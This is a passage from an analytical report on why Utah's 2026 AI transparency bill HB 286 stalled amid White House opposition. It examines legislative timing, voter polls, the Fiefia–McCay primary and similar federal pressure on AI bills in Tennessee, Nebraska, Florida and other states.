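The private talks fit the dates better. Axios's source described several conversations with Fiefia in the two weeks before February 15, a period that includes February 5. But the source did not date the first conversation, which could have come after the hold. On February 5, Fiefia was still arguing for the bill on the floor, and Snider made the motion to circle it. The talks could explain the hold only if White House officials also reached Snider or another House leader, or if Fiefia told one of them about the objections. There is no public evidence of either.

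Fiefia might also have agreed to the hold to gain time for negotiations. Ten days later he told Axios that he looked forward to "continuing the dialogue," which fits that explanation but doesn't show that he had asked for a delay.

### Doubts among legislative leaders

If Utah's leaders stopped the bill because they disliked it, there should be evidence that they had doubts before the White House became involved and that they supported other kinds of AI bills. The Senate's record fits this explanation well. Cullimore had criticized HB 286 in an interview with Deseret News by January 22, two weeks before the hold and three weeks before the memo. He also said in the interview that the Senate would probably support Fiefia's chatbot bill because it focused on consumer protection.

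There is less evidence from the House, where the bill stopped. Cutler and Hansen voiced doubts in committee, but neither was a House leader. Schultz criticized the bill only after the memo was public. If he and Snider had opposed it from the start, the simplest way to stop it would have been to leave it in the Rules Committee, but it came out within a week and reached the floor nine days after its committee hearing. HB 438 took eight days to go from its House committee to the floor, so HB 286 was moving at a normal speed until February 5.

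Something may therefore have changed in the House between late January and that date. The White House could have contacted a leader, but there are ordinary explanations too. Snider may have found too few votes, or members may have read the bill more closely as the vote approached. The technology industry may also have persuaded some of them, since TechNet had publicly called the bill "overly prescriptive and untested" on January 27.

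The leaders' doubts were also partly a response to the White House. In January, Cullimore objected, among other things, that HB 286 might conflict with the December order. A legislator who had read that order could expect trouble over the bill without hearing from the White House directly. If that expectation led House leaders to hold the bill, federal pressure did contribute, but through the order rather than the memo.

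### Whether time ran out

The timing suggests that HB 286 did not simply run out of time. The House was already debating it on February 5, and Better Utah's *Legislative Update* (2026), from an advocacy group that follows the legislature, counted 27 days left in the session on February 6. While HB 286 sat on the calendar, the House passed another AI bill, HB 438, 18 days after its first reading on February 2. The Utah Legislature's *House Schedule* (2026) set aside five hours for floor debate on February 23 alone.

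Schultz made a different argument about time in March, saying that legislators needed longer to work through the bill's regulatory questions. That could be true even with weeks left to vote. But nobody published a new version of HB 286 after January 27, while legislators wrote five substitutes for HB 438, three of them dated March 5. House leaders left no public trace of trying to repair HB 286 during the session. They may have agreed with the White House that it was unfixable, or been content to leave it for another year.

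### HB 438 and HB 276

Fiefia's other AI bill, HB 438, is a useful comparison because legislators considered it at the same time and the memo did not mention it. HB 438 would have required companies offering companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to block content that encouraged self-harm and regularly remind minors that they were not talking to a person.

The same House committee recommended HB 438 by 8 votes to 1 on February 12, the date on the memo. The House passed it 68 to 1 on February 20, five days after Axios reported the memo. House members were therefore still willing to vote for an AI bill from Fiefia after the White House's position on HB 286 had become public.

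HB 438 also had much stronger support from the leadership than HB 286. Deseret News reported that leaders backed it, and Cullimore was its Senate sponsor. According to KSL's *The trust factor*, HB 438 was part of the state's own "Pro-Human AI Initiative", while HB 286 was "independent".

The Senate rejected HB 438 on March 5. Sen. John D. Johnson had proposed a fourth substitute at 1:43 that afternoon (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026), and Cullimore proposed a fifth at 7:35 p.m., according to its time stamp (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). Twelve senators voted for the bill, 15 voted against it and two were absent (PRIA, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). The bill needed 15 votes, so it would have failed even if both absent senators had supported it.

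The bill the senators rejected was milder on at least one point than the one the House had passed. Cabrera reported in February that chatbots would have to give minors the reminder every hour. By March 5 the interval was three hours, according to an AI-written summary from Better Utah.

Industry did work against HB 438. At the Senate committee hearing on March 2, a witness for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, called parts of the bill "unclear, overly prescriptive and difficult to operationalize" and asked for more time, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances bill to restrict AI "companion" chatbots aimed at children* (2026). This AI-written summary misspells several names, including Fiefia's. It says the only vote against the bill came from "Senator McKay", who is probably Daniel McCay, Fiefia's primary opponent.

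Opponents warned in the floor debate that the definition of a companion chatbot could cover tools for education and mental health, according to Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), another AI-written summary. The industry made a similar complaint, but the similarity does not prove that lobbyists changed any votes, because senators could have reached the same objection by reading the bill.

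There is no comparable evidence that the White House opposed HB 438. Governor Cox counted the bill's failure among the session's frustrations and told PBS Utah that the White House wanted states "to do everything [they] can to protect kids." Cullimore, the reported recipient of the memo, was still revising HB 438 on the evening of the vote, so if officials had asked him to drop it, he ignored them. They could have called other senators privately, but no public evidence suggests that they did.

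The other AI bill, HB 276, became law. Rep. Ariel Defay, a Kaysville Republican, and Cullimore sponsored it. It bars AI services and online platforms from distributing fake intimate images without the consent of the person shown, according to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026). It passed the legislature on March 5, when the House accepted the Senate's changes, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a site that tracks technology policy. The governor had signed it by March 24, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). It takes effect in 2027, Utah Public Radio's *Utah targets explicit deepfake images with new takedown law* (2026) reported.

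Utah's legislators approved new duties for technology companies in HB 276 three weeks after the memo, so it is hard to argue that the White House frightened them away from AI regulation in general. Senators rejected HB 438, a chatbot bill that their majority leader sponsored, and he had serious doubts about HB 286. This suggests that HB 286 would have struggled in the Senate even without White House opposition. Its chances were poor, although McKell, another member of the leadership, might have won some votes for it, and senators who disliked the definition in HB 438 would not necessarily have opposed a transparency bill.

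The comparison is less useful for explaining what happened in the House. Utah's leaders backed the two bills about how people use AI and held the one that placed duties on the developers of the most powerful models. This is consistent with the policy Cullimore had described in January. But the held bill was also the only one of the three to which the White House is known to have objected. The House would therefore have treated the bills the same way whether its leaders were acting on their own views or on the administration's.

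On this evidence, the most likely explanation is that House leaders had their own doubts by February 5, and that the memo then made it harder for Fiefia to revive the bill. The private talks may have contributed to the hold, but that would require contacts that nobody has documented.

### What participants said about the cause

Melissa McKay, a children's online safety advocate who had testified for HB 286, told Axios in March that the White House memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. Her account can fit the dates if the bill still had a chance on February 12. McKay followed the bill closely and may have heard from legislators who changed their minds, but she did not name any in the article. She was also campaigning against White House interference, which gave her a reason to emphasize the memo over doubts within the legislature.

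Schultz knows more about what happened in the House, but he had the opposite incentive. A speaker who holds a bill because the White House objects has reason to present the decision as his own. In February he said he understood some of the administration's concerns, and in March he told Deseret News that his own objection was that the bill went well beyond protecting children. He may have held both views. He did not say whether he would have allowed a vote if the White House had not objected.

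Cullimore's account is more convincing because it was much the same before and after the memo. On March 3 he told Deseret News that HB 286 departed from Utah's approach by trying to shape a widely used technology instead of responding to a particular product. His opposition therefore did not begin with the memo, but he had no direct control over the House calendar.

Fiefia did not assign blame in his statement to KSL after the session. He called HB 286 a bill "meant to start an important conversation" and promised to refine the approach with industry before the next session. He would need the same leaders' support for a new bill, so he had good reason not to accuse them of giving in. KSL was blunter, writing in its headline that the White House had knocked down Utah's "shield against AI harm".

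### Records that could settle the question

The recording of the February 5 House floor debate is the easiest place to look for an answer, because Snider may have explained his motion before the vote. If he asked for time to prepare an amendment, that would suggest he expected the bill to return. The private talks or the December order would become a much stronger explanation if he mentioned the federal government. The recording would also show whether Fiefia objected.

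Messages and phone records from House leaders would matter more. Records of any contact between the White House and Schultz or Snider from January 20 to February 5 would supply the main evidence missing from the case for the private talks. Notes from a Republican caucus meeting, or Snider's count of likely votes, could show whether the bill had 38 supporters when he stopped it. Requests to the legislature's drafting office after that date would show whether anyone tried to write a second substitute, and whether that work stopped when the memo arrived.

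The White House has its own records of these contacts, but they may not be public for years. Under the Presidential Records Act, people can't request a president's records until five years after the administration ends, which would be January 2034 if Trump serves his full term. Sooner than that, Snider could say why he made the motion, and Fiefia could say whether he agreed to it and when the White House first called him.

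## Responses from officials, campaigners and voters

Fiefia was conciliatory toward the White House when the memo became public but openly criticized the administration less than a month later. In February he told Axios that any responsible AI policy needed "clear guardrails" but that he hoped to find "common ground" with the administration. When KUER asked him that week whether he agreed that his bill was unfixable, he didn't answer directly but said that AI regulation would continue and that "this will just be the beginning."

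In an interview published on March 11, when the session was over and he no longer needed the House to revive the bill, he told Bloomberg Government that "silencing states is not the answer." He expected the debate to resume in 2027, perhaps over a stronger bill. Later in March he told NPR that HB 286 had never received a vote because of the memo. But the House had stopped work on the bill a week before the memo's date. He still wanted federal lawmakers to have a role in AI policy, but said a gridlocked Congress "not only will not act, they can't act."

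In April a group of Republican activists asked Fiefia, who was running in a Republican primary, about defying the administration. He replied that standing up for states' rights was especially important when a fellow Republican held power, because it demonstrated the principle, according to the Associated Press. He added that he agreed with much of what Trump said on taxes. His answer presented the dispute as a disagreement over one policy.

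Utah's legislative leaders said little about the memo. Cullimore's office did not answer Axios's questions, and Schultz and McKell commented only briefly on the administration's security concerns.

### Governor Cox

Cox responded on February 19 at a summit of governors in Washington. He said AI "regulation should be left to the states," KUER reported, but he also supported Trump's aim of speeding up American AI, according to Route Fifty. He distinguished between companies that develop models to compete with China and those that sell "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". He promised to step in when companies did the latter, and predicted that the Supreme Court would back him.

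He may have been thinking of *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check their users' ages. That ruling gave him some reason to be confident about sexual content, but it has little bearing on whether a state can make a company publish its risk assessments.

Cox's distinction resembles the one Senate leaders drew between developing AI and using it, and his example fits HB 438 better than HB 286. His statement that government should regulate AI companies "to make sure they don't destroy humankind" is closer to the catastrophic-risk half of HB 286. But in the remarks that KUER and Route Fifty quoted, he defended the states' authority in general and did not ask legislators to pass Fiefia's bill.

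In September Cox joined governors of both parties in urging the federal government to put guardrails on AI development. He wanted Congress to create a national framework, and his proposals included whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). HB 286 would have introduced versions of both in Utah. By then Trump was calling concerns about AI a "HOAX" and saying that the only safeguard needed was a "high IQ" president. Cox had moved closer to the White House in supporting a national framework, but he still disagreed strongly with Trump about what it should contain.

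### Letters and billboards

Most of the organized support for HB 286 after the memo came in the last week of February, when the bill had been on hold for almost three weeks. In a letter to Cox and the legislative leaders, parents from ParentsRISE! called the bill "the bare minimum" of accountability and said they were watching a "deadly cycle" begin again, in which a powerful industry moves fast and dismisses concerns. They argued that unelected officials in Washington who would not discuss the bill on its merits had "not earned the authority to kill it", according to Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*. The group's experience of harm to children is relevant to the bill's child protection plans and incident reports, but less so to its rules on weapons or stolen model weights.

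About a dozen children's safety organizations, led by the Child First Policy Center, wrote to legislative leaders the same week. The center is a Utah advocacy group where Melissa McKay is policy director. The organizations wrote that nothing in HB 286 "runs counter to the priorities of the Republican Party", according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). This claim was hard to defend in full, because the December order was aimed partly at disclosure rules like those in HB 286. Their argument about child safety was stronger, because the administration said it supported protecting children.

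McKay's group also paid a "few thousand dollars" for digital billboards at four locations in downtown Salt Lake City. In one design, the group told Sacks to "stay away from our AI transparency bills" and said that Utah families supported HB 286. In the other, it said that 90 percent of Utahns supported "AI transparency and child safety legislation." McKay told Axios that an "unelected Silicon Valley adviser" should not be able to pressure the state.

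Other critics also focused on Sacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, blamed him in its first statement on the memo. In *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, MacKenzie reports that the group's president, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way." Sacks was an obvious target as the administration's best-known opponent of state AI laws, but the memo came from a different office and does not mention him.

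When Axios asked about HB 286 and the billboards, a White House official gave the same assurance about child safety that NPR later received, but did not explain what was wrong with the bill.

The billboards were due to run for a week from February 26, so they should still have been up when the House returned HB 286 to the Rules Committee on March 3. Neither the billboards nor the letters visibly affected that decision. A campaign in early February, when Snider moved to hold the bill, would have had a better chance of influencing members before they had to choose a side.

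### The March 3 letter to Trump

Republican legislators in other states also protested. On March 3 a group of them wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing lawmakers "in Utah and other states" to abandon AI bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose 51 signers came from 22 states and included 13 from Ohio. The organization also gathered the signatures, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026).

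The signers began by praising Trump's AI Action Plan and American leadership in AI. They then argued from federalism that states could test policies that might later inform a national framework. They accepted that the administration had an interest in preventing inconsistent rules and offered to help. But they wrote that recent events looked like more than "a desire for coordination", because officials seemed to want to stop states from holding the industry accountable at all. They asked the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws and to treat legislators as partners.

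*White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, the next AI policy newsletter from the law firm Mintz, wrongly says that the letter cited the child-safety exception in the December order. The legislators did not mention that order, and the only presidential order they cited was from January 2025. They could have made a more pointed complaint by quoting Sacks's promise to leave child-safety laws alone, but they appealed to Trump's stated goals instead.

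The letter is evidence of how Republicans outside Utah received the memo. It is not independent evidence of what the White House did, because the signers relied on a New York Post article about Utah and a Daily Signal article about Florida for their account of the pressure on states.

Rep. Paul Cutler and Sen. Heidi Balderree were the only Utah legislators who signed; Fiefia and McKell did not. Cutler had voted for HB 286 in committee despite his doubts about its definitions, and by signing he objected to the White House's intervention.

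Nine months earlier, 62 Utah legislators had signed Fiefia's letter against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, but signing that letter took less courage. Members of both parties were writing to their own US senators about a proposal in Congress, at a colleague's request. In 2026 an outside group was asking Republicans to criticize the president's staff in a letter to the president. The session was also in its last week, so some members may never have seen the request. The small number of signers from Utah at least suggests that few Republicans there were eager to fight Trump publicly over HB 286.

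The letter came too late to help the bill, which the House returned to the Rules Committee the same day. The White House did not directly answer Axios' questions about the letter. Rep. Thad Claggett, one of the Ohio signers, said he still planned to ask the White House for its views on his own AI bill once it was ready.

### Conservative commentary

Several conservative writers criticized the memo. Justin Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, called HB 286 "common-sense" legislation in the Washington Examiner. He agreed with the White House that heavy regulation could hold AI back, but argued that someone would set rules for AI companies whatever Utah did. Multinational companies often follow the strictest rules they face anywhere, so without American rules, he wrote, Americans could end up under standards written in Europe or China.

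His argument for American rules supports a federal statute as much as a state one. To defend a state law, he had to add that Congress was unlikely to regulate AI meaningfully soon. HB 286 also could not have freed any company from European or Chinese law. His article, published on March 4, described Utah Republicans as "advancing" the bill, though the House had sent it back to the Rules Committee the day before.

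An opinion article in Deseret News, aimed at Utah's Republican legislators, conceded that nobody should defy party leaders needlessly. But it argued that loyalty "should go both ways" and that the White House had broken its word to Republican states. It added that legislators also owed loyalty to the Constitution, their families, their consciences and their voters. This was probably the right argument for that audience, since a legislator who agreed with HB 286 could still hesitate to oppose Trump, but it would not have persuaded one who thought the bill was bad.

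The political magazine Compact urged Trump to support Republican states and called his authority to block their AI laws "dubious at best." It also described Utah as the first major target of the "new executive power" in the December order. That is an overstatement, because the White House did not use any of the order's tools against Utah. Both articles contrasted Utah, "a reliably red state", with Colorado, California and New York in similar words, so they should probably not count as entirely separate reactions.

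Few people outside the administration defended the memo. Daniel McCay came closest, telling the Associated Press that the bill's failure was a good thing and that he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations." In the comments the AP printed, he did not say whether the White House should have intervened. The Deseret News article opposing HB 286 was probably not a response to the memo, since it appeared on February 12, three days before the memo became public.

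The lack of defenders does not prove that the memo was unpopular among Republicans. Opponents of the bill had little reason to speak once the House had stopped it. Those who also believed in states' rights could oppose HB 286 on its merits without having to justify federal pressure on a state legislature.

### Polls of Utah voters

Campaigners on both sides could cite polls. Supporters of the bill relied on one by the polling firm Public Opinion Strategies, which Deseret News reported in January, and on a survey described in the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026). The Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank in Utah, published a third poll with a more mixed result, which its executive director analyzed in *Utah & AI* (Monson, 2026).

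| Pollster | Sponsor | Dates | Utah voters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Opinion Strategies | Secure AI Project and Encode AI | January 2026 | Not given in press reports | Cannot be calculated |
| Institute for Family Studies | Same | December 2025 | More than 500 | About 4.4 points |
| Y2 Analytics | Sutherland Institute | January 27 to February 9, 2026 | 1,147 | 2.9 points |

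All three pollsters finished polling before the memo's date, so they could not have asked about it. Their results show voters' views on AI rules before the White House intervened in Utah.

#### The 90 percent figure

The claim that 90 percent of Utah voters backed HB 286 comes from the Public Opinion Strategies poll. The poll's two sponsors both wanted the bill to pass. The Secure AI Project had helped shape it, and Encode AI is a youth advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation. The exact questions and the sample matter more because of the sponsors' interest, though that interest does not make the poll wrong.

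The headline of the press release published by Utah Policy stated that 90 percent supported "the bill". The question described in the text was more general. In it, 90 percent of voters, 76 percent of them strongly, agreed that AI developers should have to adopt "safety and security protocols" against critical risks and harm to children. As described, the question did not mention penalties, costs or the possibility that Congress would act instead, so a voter could agree with it and still dislike parts of HB 286.

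Deseret News, which obtained the poll, reported that more than 90 percent of respondents supported every component of the bill, around 80 percent of them strongly. If the pollsters described each component fairly, that is better evidence of support for HB 286 than the single question in the press release. But voters tend to agree with safety proposals when they don't hear the arguments against them. The claim on the billboard with the 90 percent figure was more cautious than the one in the press release, since it was about support for a kind of legislation rather than for HB 286 itself.

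On a question closer to the dispute with the White House, 61 percent of voters in the same poll opposed Trump's order on state AI laws. That majority was much smaller than the one for safety rules. This suggests that a sizable group of voters wanted safety rules but did not oppose the order, perhaps because they preferred federal rules, had no opinion or trusted Trump.

#### The Institute for Family Studies survey

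The Institute for Family Studies surveyed 6,200 voters nationwide and included extra people from Utah and five other states so that it could report results for each. In Utah, 63 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats supported the right of states to regulate AI. Seventy percent took a negative view of how AI would affect society.

The margin of error for the Utah results depends on the roughly 500 people asked there and not on the national total. For a simple random sample of 500, the usual formula at 95 percent confidence gives

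1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.044,

or about 4.4 percentage points either way. The 0.5 stands for a result of 50 percent, where the uncertainty is greatest. For a result of 70 percent the margin is about 4 points, so the true figure would probably lie between 66 and 74 percent. Adjusting the sample to match the population usually makes the margin somewhat larger.

Results for one party are less certain because they come from fewer people. If 100 of the 500 respondents were Democrats, for example, the margin of error for their 68 percent would be about 9 points. The survey therefore supports the claim that most Democrats and most Republicans in Utah favored states' rights on AI, but it is not good evidence that the two groups differed.

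The Deseret News article on party loyalty also reported that more than 70 percent of Utah voters in the survey wanted AI companies held seriously liable if their systems caused major damage to infrastructure or were used to do serious harm. HB 286 would have fined companies for breaking its transparency rules, not for harm their models caused. These voters might well have supported HB 286 too, but this question did not measure support for the bill.

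Michael Toscano and Grant Bailey wrote up the Utah results and concluded that voters would not agree with the White House that the bill was unfixable. They had no direct evidence for this, since the institute ran the survey before Fiefia had published the bill. The survey also quoted Sacks, without naming him, on cutting red tape to help American companies win. Thirty percent of Utah voters agreed with the quotation and 29 percent disagreed. Toscano and Bailey treated this as a poor result for Sacks, but voters were almost evenly split and many took neither side.

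#### The Sutherland Institute poll

In the Sutherland Institute's poll, between 73 and 87 percent of Utah voters also supported some AI regulation in every area they were asked about except family life, where Monson thought the question might have confused people. But when voters ranked who should be responsible for children's safety with AI, they put parents first, followed by technology companies and schools, with state and federal governments last.

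Monson concluded that voters did not want government to take over the responsibilities of parents, companies and schools, and recommended general guidelines that left all three some freedom. Opponents of HB 286 could cite this result, but the bill did not clearly conflict with it. HB 286 would have required companies to write and follow their own safety plans, which is one way to make them responsible. Someone can also believe that parents are primarily responsible for children and still want a law to inform parents of a chatbot's risks.

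Together, the polls make it likely that most Utah voters supported rules on AI safety, but they do not measure opinion of the memo. A voter could favor strict safety rules and agree with the White House that Congress should write them, or oppose HB 286 and resent the White House for interfering. To measure opinion of the intervention, a pollster would have had to describe the bill and the memo and ask whether legislators should have gone ahead with the bill.

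### The 2026 election

Fiefia's race for the state Senate was the closest thing to a vote on the dispute, though an imperfect one, since the memo was not his reason for running. He had announced his challenge to McCay in 2025, according to KSL's *This Utah Republican is challenging a longtime GOP lawmaker*. McCay said that Fiefia had agreed to endorse him only weeks earlier.

In April Fiefia won nearly 59 percent of the delegates at the state Republican convention, just short of what he needed to avoid a primary. He beat McCay in the primary on June 23 by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. Few people voted in the race. The Daily Herald reported an early count of 5,067 votes to 2,268.

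#### What the campaign was about

McCay ran on his experience and on leading efforts to cut taxes by $1.5 billion, while Fiefia said voters were tired of hearing the same promises from the same people, according to KSL's *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary*. Fiefia often talked about AI and social media, and argued that the legislature needed more members who understood technology. He told activists in April that AI was "going to be our biggest fight". McCay had publicly welcomed the failure of HB 286, so the primary gave voters a choice on the issue.

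The candidates differed less on data centers, which were also an issue because of a large project that the investor Kevin O'Leary was backing in Box Elder County. Fiefia supported data centers that brought a "true net benefit" and wanted a more open approval process, while McCay opposed giving developers taxpayer incentives to build one in a desert.

McCay instead attributed his defeat to voters who were upset about the prices of gas, food and housing and wanted change, according to the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). He had reason to prefer an explanation that did not involve his own record, but other results that night lend it some support. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) reported that Adams and Rep. Trevor Lee also lost to Republican challengers. Voters were evidently willing to remove Republican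 incumbents in races where Fiefia's bill was not the main issue.

#### Campaign money

Fiefia criticized "AI super PAC" and "tech oligarch" money during the campaign, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. One super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million from technology executives and investors to support candidates who favored lighter AI regulation.

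AI money reached other Utah races. A group in Leading the Future's network reserved $450,000 in television advertising to support Ben McAdams in a Democratic primary for Congress, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*. On the other side, the AI developer Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favor safety and transparency rules.

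News coverage of the Fiefia–McCay race did not report who funded either campaign or whether any AI group spent money on the race. Utah candidates must disclose their donors, so their filings could show who funded the campaigns. Without those figures, it is unclear whether Fiefia overcame industry money or whether groups favoring regulation helped him win.

Axios concluded from the June primaries that challenging the AI industry was not "politically toxic." Fiefia's result supports that modest claim, because more than two-thirds of Republican voters in his district chose him knowing that he had criticized the administration's AI policy. It does not establish that they chose him for that reason. On the same day in New York, Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary after Leading the Future had made him its top target. His opponent had co-sponsored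 the act, so Bores's defeat was not a vote against AI regulation.

After the primary for the Senate seat, Fiefia told Axios, "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." He won the seat in November and was due to speak on a panel about federal preemption in Washington on December 1, according to Broadband Breakfast. In 2027 he will join the chamber that voted down his chatbot bill.

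## White House pressure on AI bills in other states

In early 2026, the White House lobbied legislators or governors over AI bills in Utah and at least five other Republican-led states, which PYMNTS lists as Florida, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage reprinted in National Review's *Trump Is Correct* (2026), that the White House office that deals with states had told officials in Florida and Utah that their bills went against Trump's agenda. The Utah memo used similar wording. In February, people familiar with the matter told The Daily Signal they feared the White House would turn next to similar bills in Tennessee and Nebraska, and it had done so by April.

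The table adds Ohio and Virginia, where no White House contact is known but legislators took the administration's position into account.

| State | Bill | Known contact | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286: safety and child protection plans | Memo and private talks | House held the bill before the date on the memo | Failed March 6 without a floor vote |
| Florida | SB 482, the "AI Bill of Rights": mainly chatbot limits and parental controls | White House contacted the House speaker and his staff | Speaker refused to take it up; governor and Senate kept trying | Senate passed it twice; House never voted |
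| Tennessee | SB 2171: safety and child protection plans | Phone call to the sponsor | Sponsor deleted parts of the bill | Died in the Senate in April |
| Nebraska | LB 1083: safety and child protection plans | Talks with legislators and the governor's staff | Committee replaced the text with a chatbot bill | Postponed indefinitely April 17 |
| Louisiana | Nearly 20 AI bills | Two calls with the Senate president | Sponsors shelved at least seven | Bills on sexual images of children advanced |
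| Missouri | Liability for harm from AI | Sponsor called the White House | Sponsor offered to soften the bill | Blocked in the Senate |
| Virginia | More than a dozen AI bills | None known | Democratic majority postponed or killed them | Many put off until 2027 |
| Ohio | HB 469: no legal personhood for AI | None known; sponsor planned to ask for views | Sponsor was rewriting the bill in March | Three hearings in 2025, no vote listed |

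Utah is the only state known to have received the White House's opposition in writing.

### Tennessee

Republican Sen. Ken Yager of Tennessee introduced SB 2171, a bill much like HB 286. It would have required AI developers with at least $500 million in revenue to publish plans for catastrophic risks, and companies running chatbots that minors were likely to use to publish child-safety plans, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026). MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reported that Yager was still promoting both requirements at a committee hearing on March 24.

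Two weeks later he had dropped one of them. On April 7 Yager told another Senate committee that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning, according to Axios. He said the new version regulated "only chatbots" and did not cover a company just because it was a frontier developer. This is the clearest evidence of White House influence on a bill in any of these states, because the sponsor described it publicly the same day. In Utah the equivalent details come from one unnamed source.

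The technology industry may also have influenced Yager. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, had sent testimony against the bill to the same committee the day before. It called the bill's requirements vague and costly and warned of a conflict with federal AI policy. But Yager credited the White House with the amendment, and he had no obvious reason to do so if the idea had come from industry.

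It is less certain how much of the bill the amendments removed. MultiState reported that Yager had supported removing the rules on frontier models. But StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*, published about a week later, described plans for catastrophic risks as part of the bill and said it was unclear which amendments came from the administration. StateScoop may have been describing an earlier version. The Senate also lists three amendments from April 10 and 14, any of which could have changed the text again.

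Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, the advocacy group that helped shape HB 286, cited the White House's involvement in the bill's favor. He told a Tennessee advisory council on April 14 that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the version going to the Senate floor included its feedback.

The bill failed despite the changes. The Senate sent it back to committee on April 15, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead on April 24. The House passed its own version 94 to 0 on April 16, but the Senate only received it, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). No public account explains why senators stopped a bill that the White House had helped to rewrite.

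One possible reason is that they no longer needed it. A separate chatbot bill, sponsored by a Democrat, passed the Senate 31 to 0 on April 14 and the House 90 to 0 a week later, according to PolicyRisk's *Tennessee SB 1700* (2026). Once Yager had reduced his bill to chatbots, it partly overlapped with this one, which was already advancing.

### Nebraska

Sen. Tanya Storer's LB 1083 in Nebraska also closely resembled HB 286, with the same computing threshold, incident-reporting deadlines and schedule for risk summaries. At its hearing on February 9, the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Secure AI Project testified for it and nobody testified against, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026).

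The committee then voted 7 to 0 to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text with that of a chatbot bill by another senator, Dave Murman. The new text would have banned minors from using chatbots with humanlike features, required age checks and let users sue for up to $10,000 per incident, or more if their losses were greater. Storer's original gave users no right to sue. Axios described LB 1083 after the change as "narrowly focused on chatbots," which is accurate about its subject but could suggest that the new text was milder. The amendment was an odd result if White House officials wanted lighter rules for AI companies in general. It makes more sense if their main concern was the rules for frontier developers.

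Axios reported that White House officials had spoken to Nebraska legislators to push for changes, but did not say whether they did so before or after the committee's vote. Officials also talked to the staff of Governor Jim Pillen, who afterwards signaled that keeping federal broadband money mattered more than AI regulation, according to PYMNTS. Storer gave up her bill and said she was "disappointed that states are being told to wait", which suggests she did not see the chatbot text as a successful compromise.

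The Legislature postponed LB 1083 indefinitely on April 17 (LegiScan, *NE LB1083*, 2026). Three days earlier, the governor had signed a bill containing a different chatbot law, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, which had passed 49 to 0 (LegiScan, *NE LB525*, 2026). As in Tennessee, legislators removed the rules for frontier developers, let the remaining bill die and passed chatbot rules in another bill.

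### Florida

Governor DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights was much less like HB 286. It would have banned companion chatbots for minors, required chatbots to remind users often that they were not human, and let parents keep their children from using AI software in elementary school, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). These rules govern how people use AI, and many protect children. Judging by its public statements, the administration should have been willing to leave most of them to Florida.

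Sources told The Daily Signal in February that the White House had nevertheless contacted House Speaker Daniel Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. Perez openly agreed with the White House, telling reporters in March that its position and the House's "have both been pretty clear publicly" and that AI was a federal matter, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 the same day, but the House did not take it up.

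DeSantis tried again by including AI in a special session that began on April 28. The Senate passed the bill with one vote against, but no House member had filed a version and Perez refused to consider it. DeSantis accused House Republicans of serving the "Big Tech cartel." *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the super PAC Leading the Future had endorsed Perez the week before. A Florida Republican operative told Mitchell that DeSantis could call another special session after Perez's term as speaker ended in November. WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill* reported that supporters were still campaigning for the bill in May.

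The White House probably did not cause the bill's defeat. A source close to House leaders told The Daily Signal that Perez had opposed it before he heard from Washington. Such a source would naturally want to make the speaker look independent, but Perez's House had also assigned its version to four committees, which has historically been a sign that leaders dislike a bill, according to Around Osceola's *DeSantis, state House of Representatives differ on AI legislation*. Perez and DeSantis had also been feuding since 2025, and on the day Perez rejected the AI bill, he also rejected the governor's vaccine bill, which was unrelated to the White House's AI policy.

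In both Florida and Utah, the administration opposed a bill that a legislative leader already disliked, and that leader's chamber never voted on it. A White House objection gives such a leader another reason to refuse a vote, one that is hard for fellow Republicans to attack.

### Broadband money in Louisiana, Missouri and Virginia

In three other states, legislators cited the December order's threat to broadband funding as a reason to drop or block AI bills. Nobody is known to have warned Fiefia about federal money.

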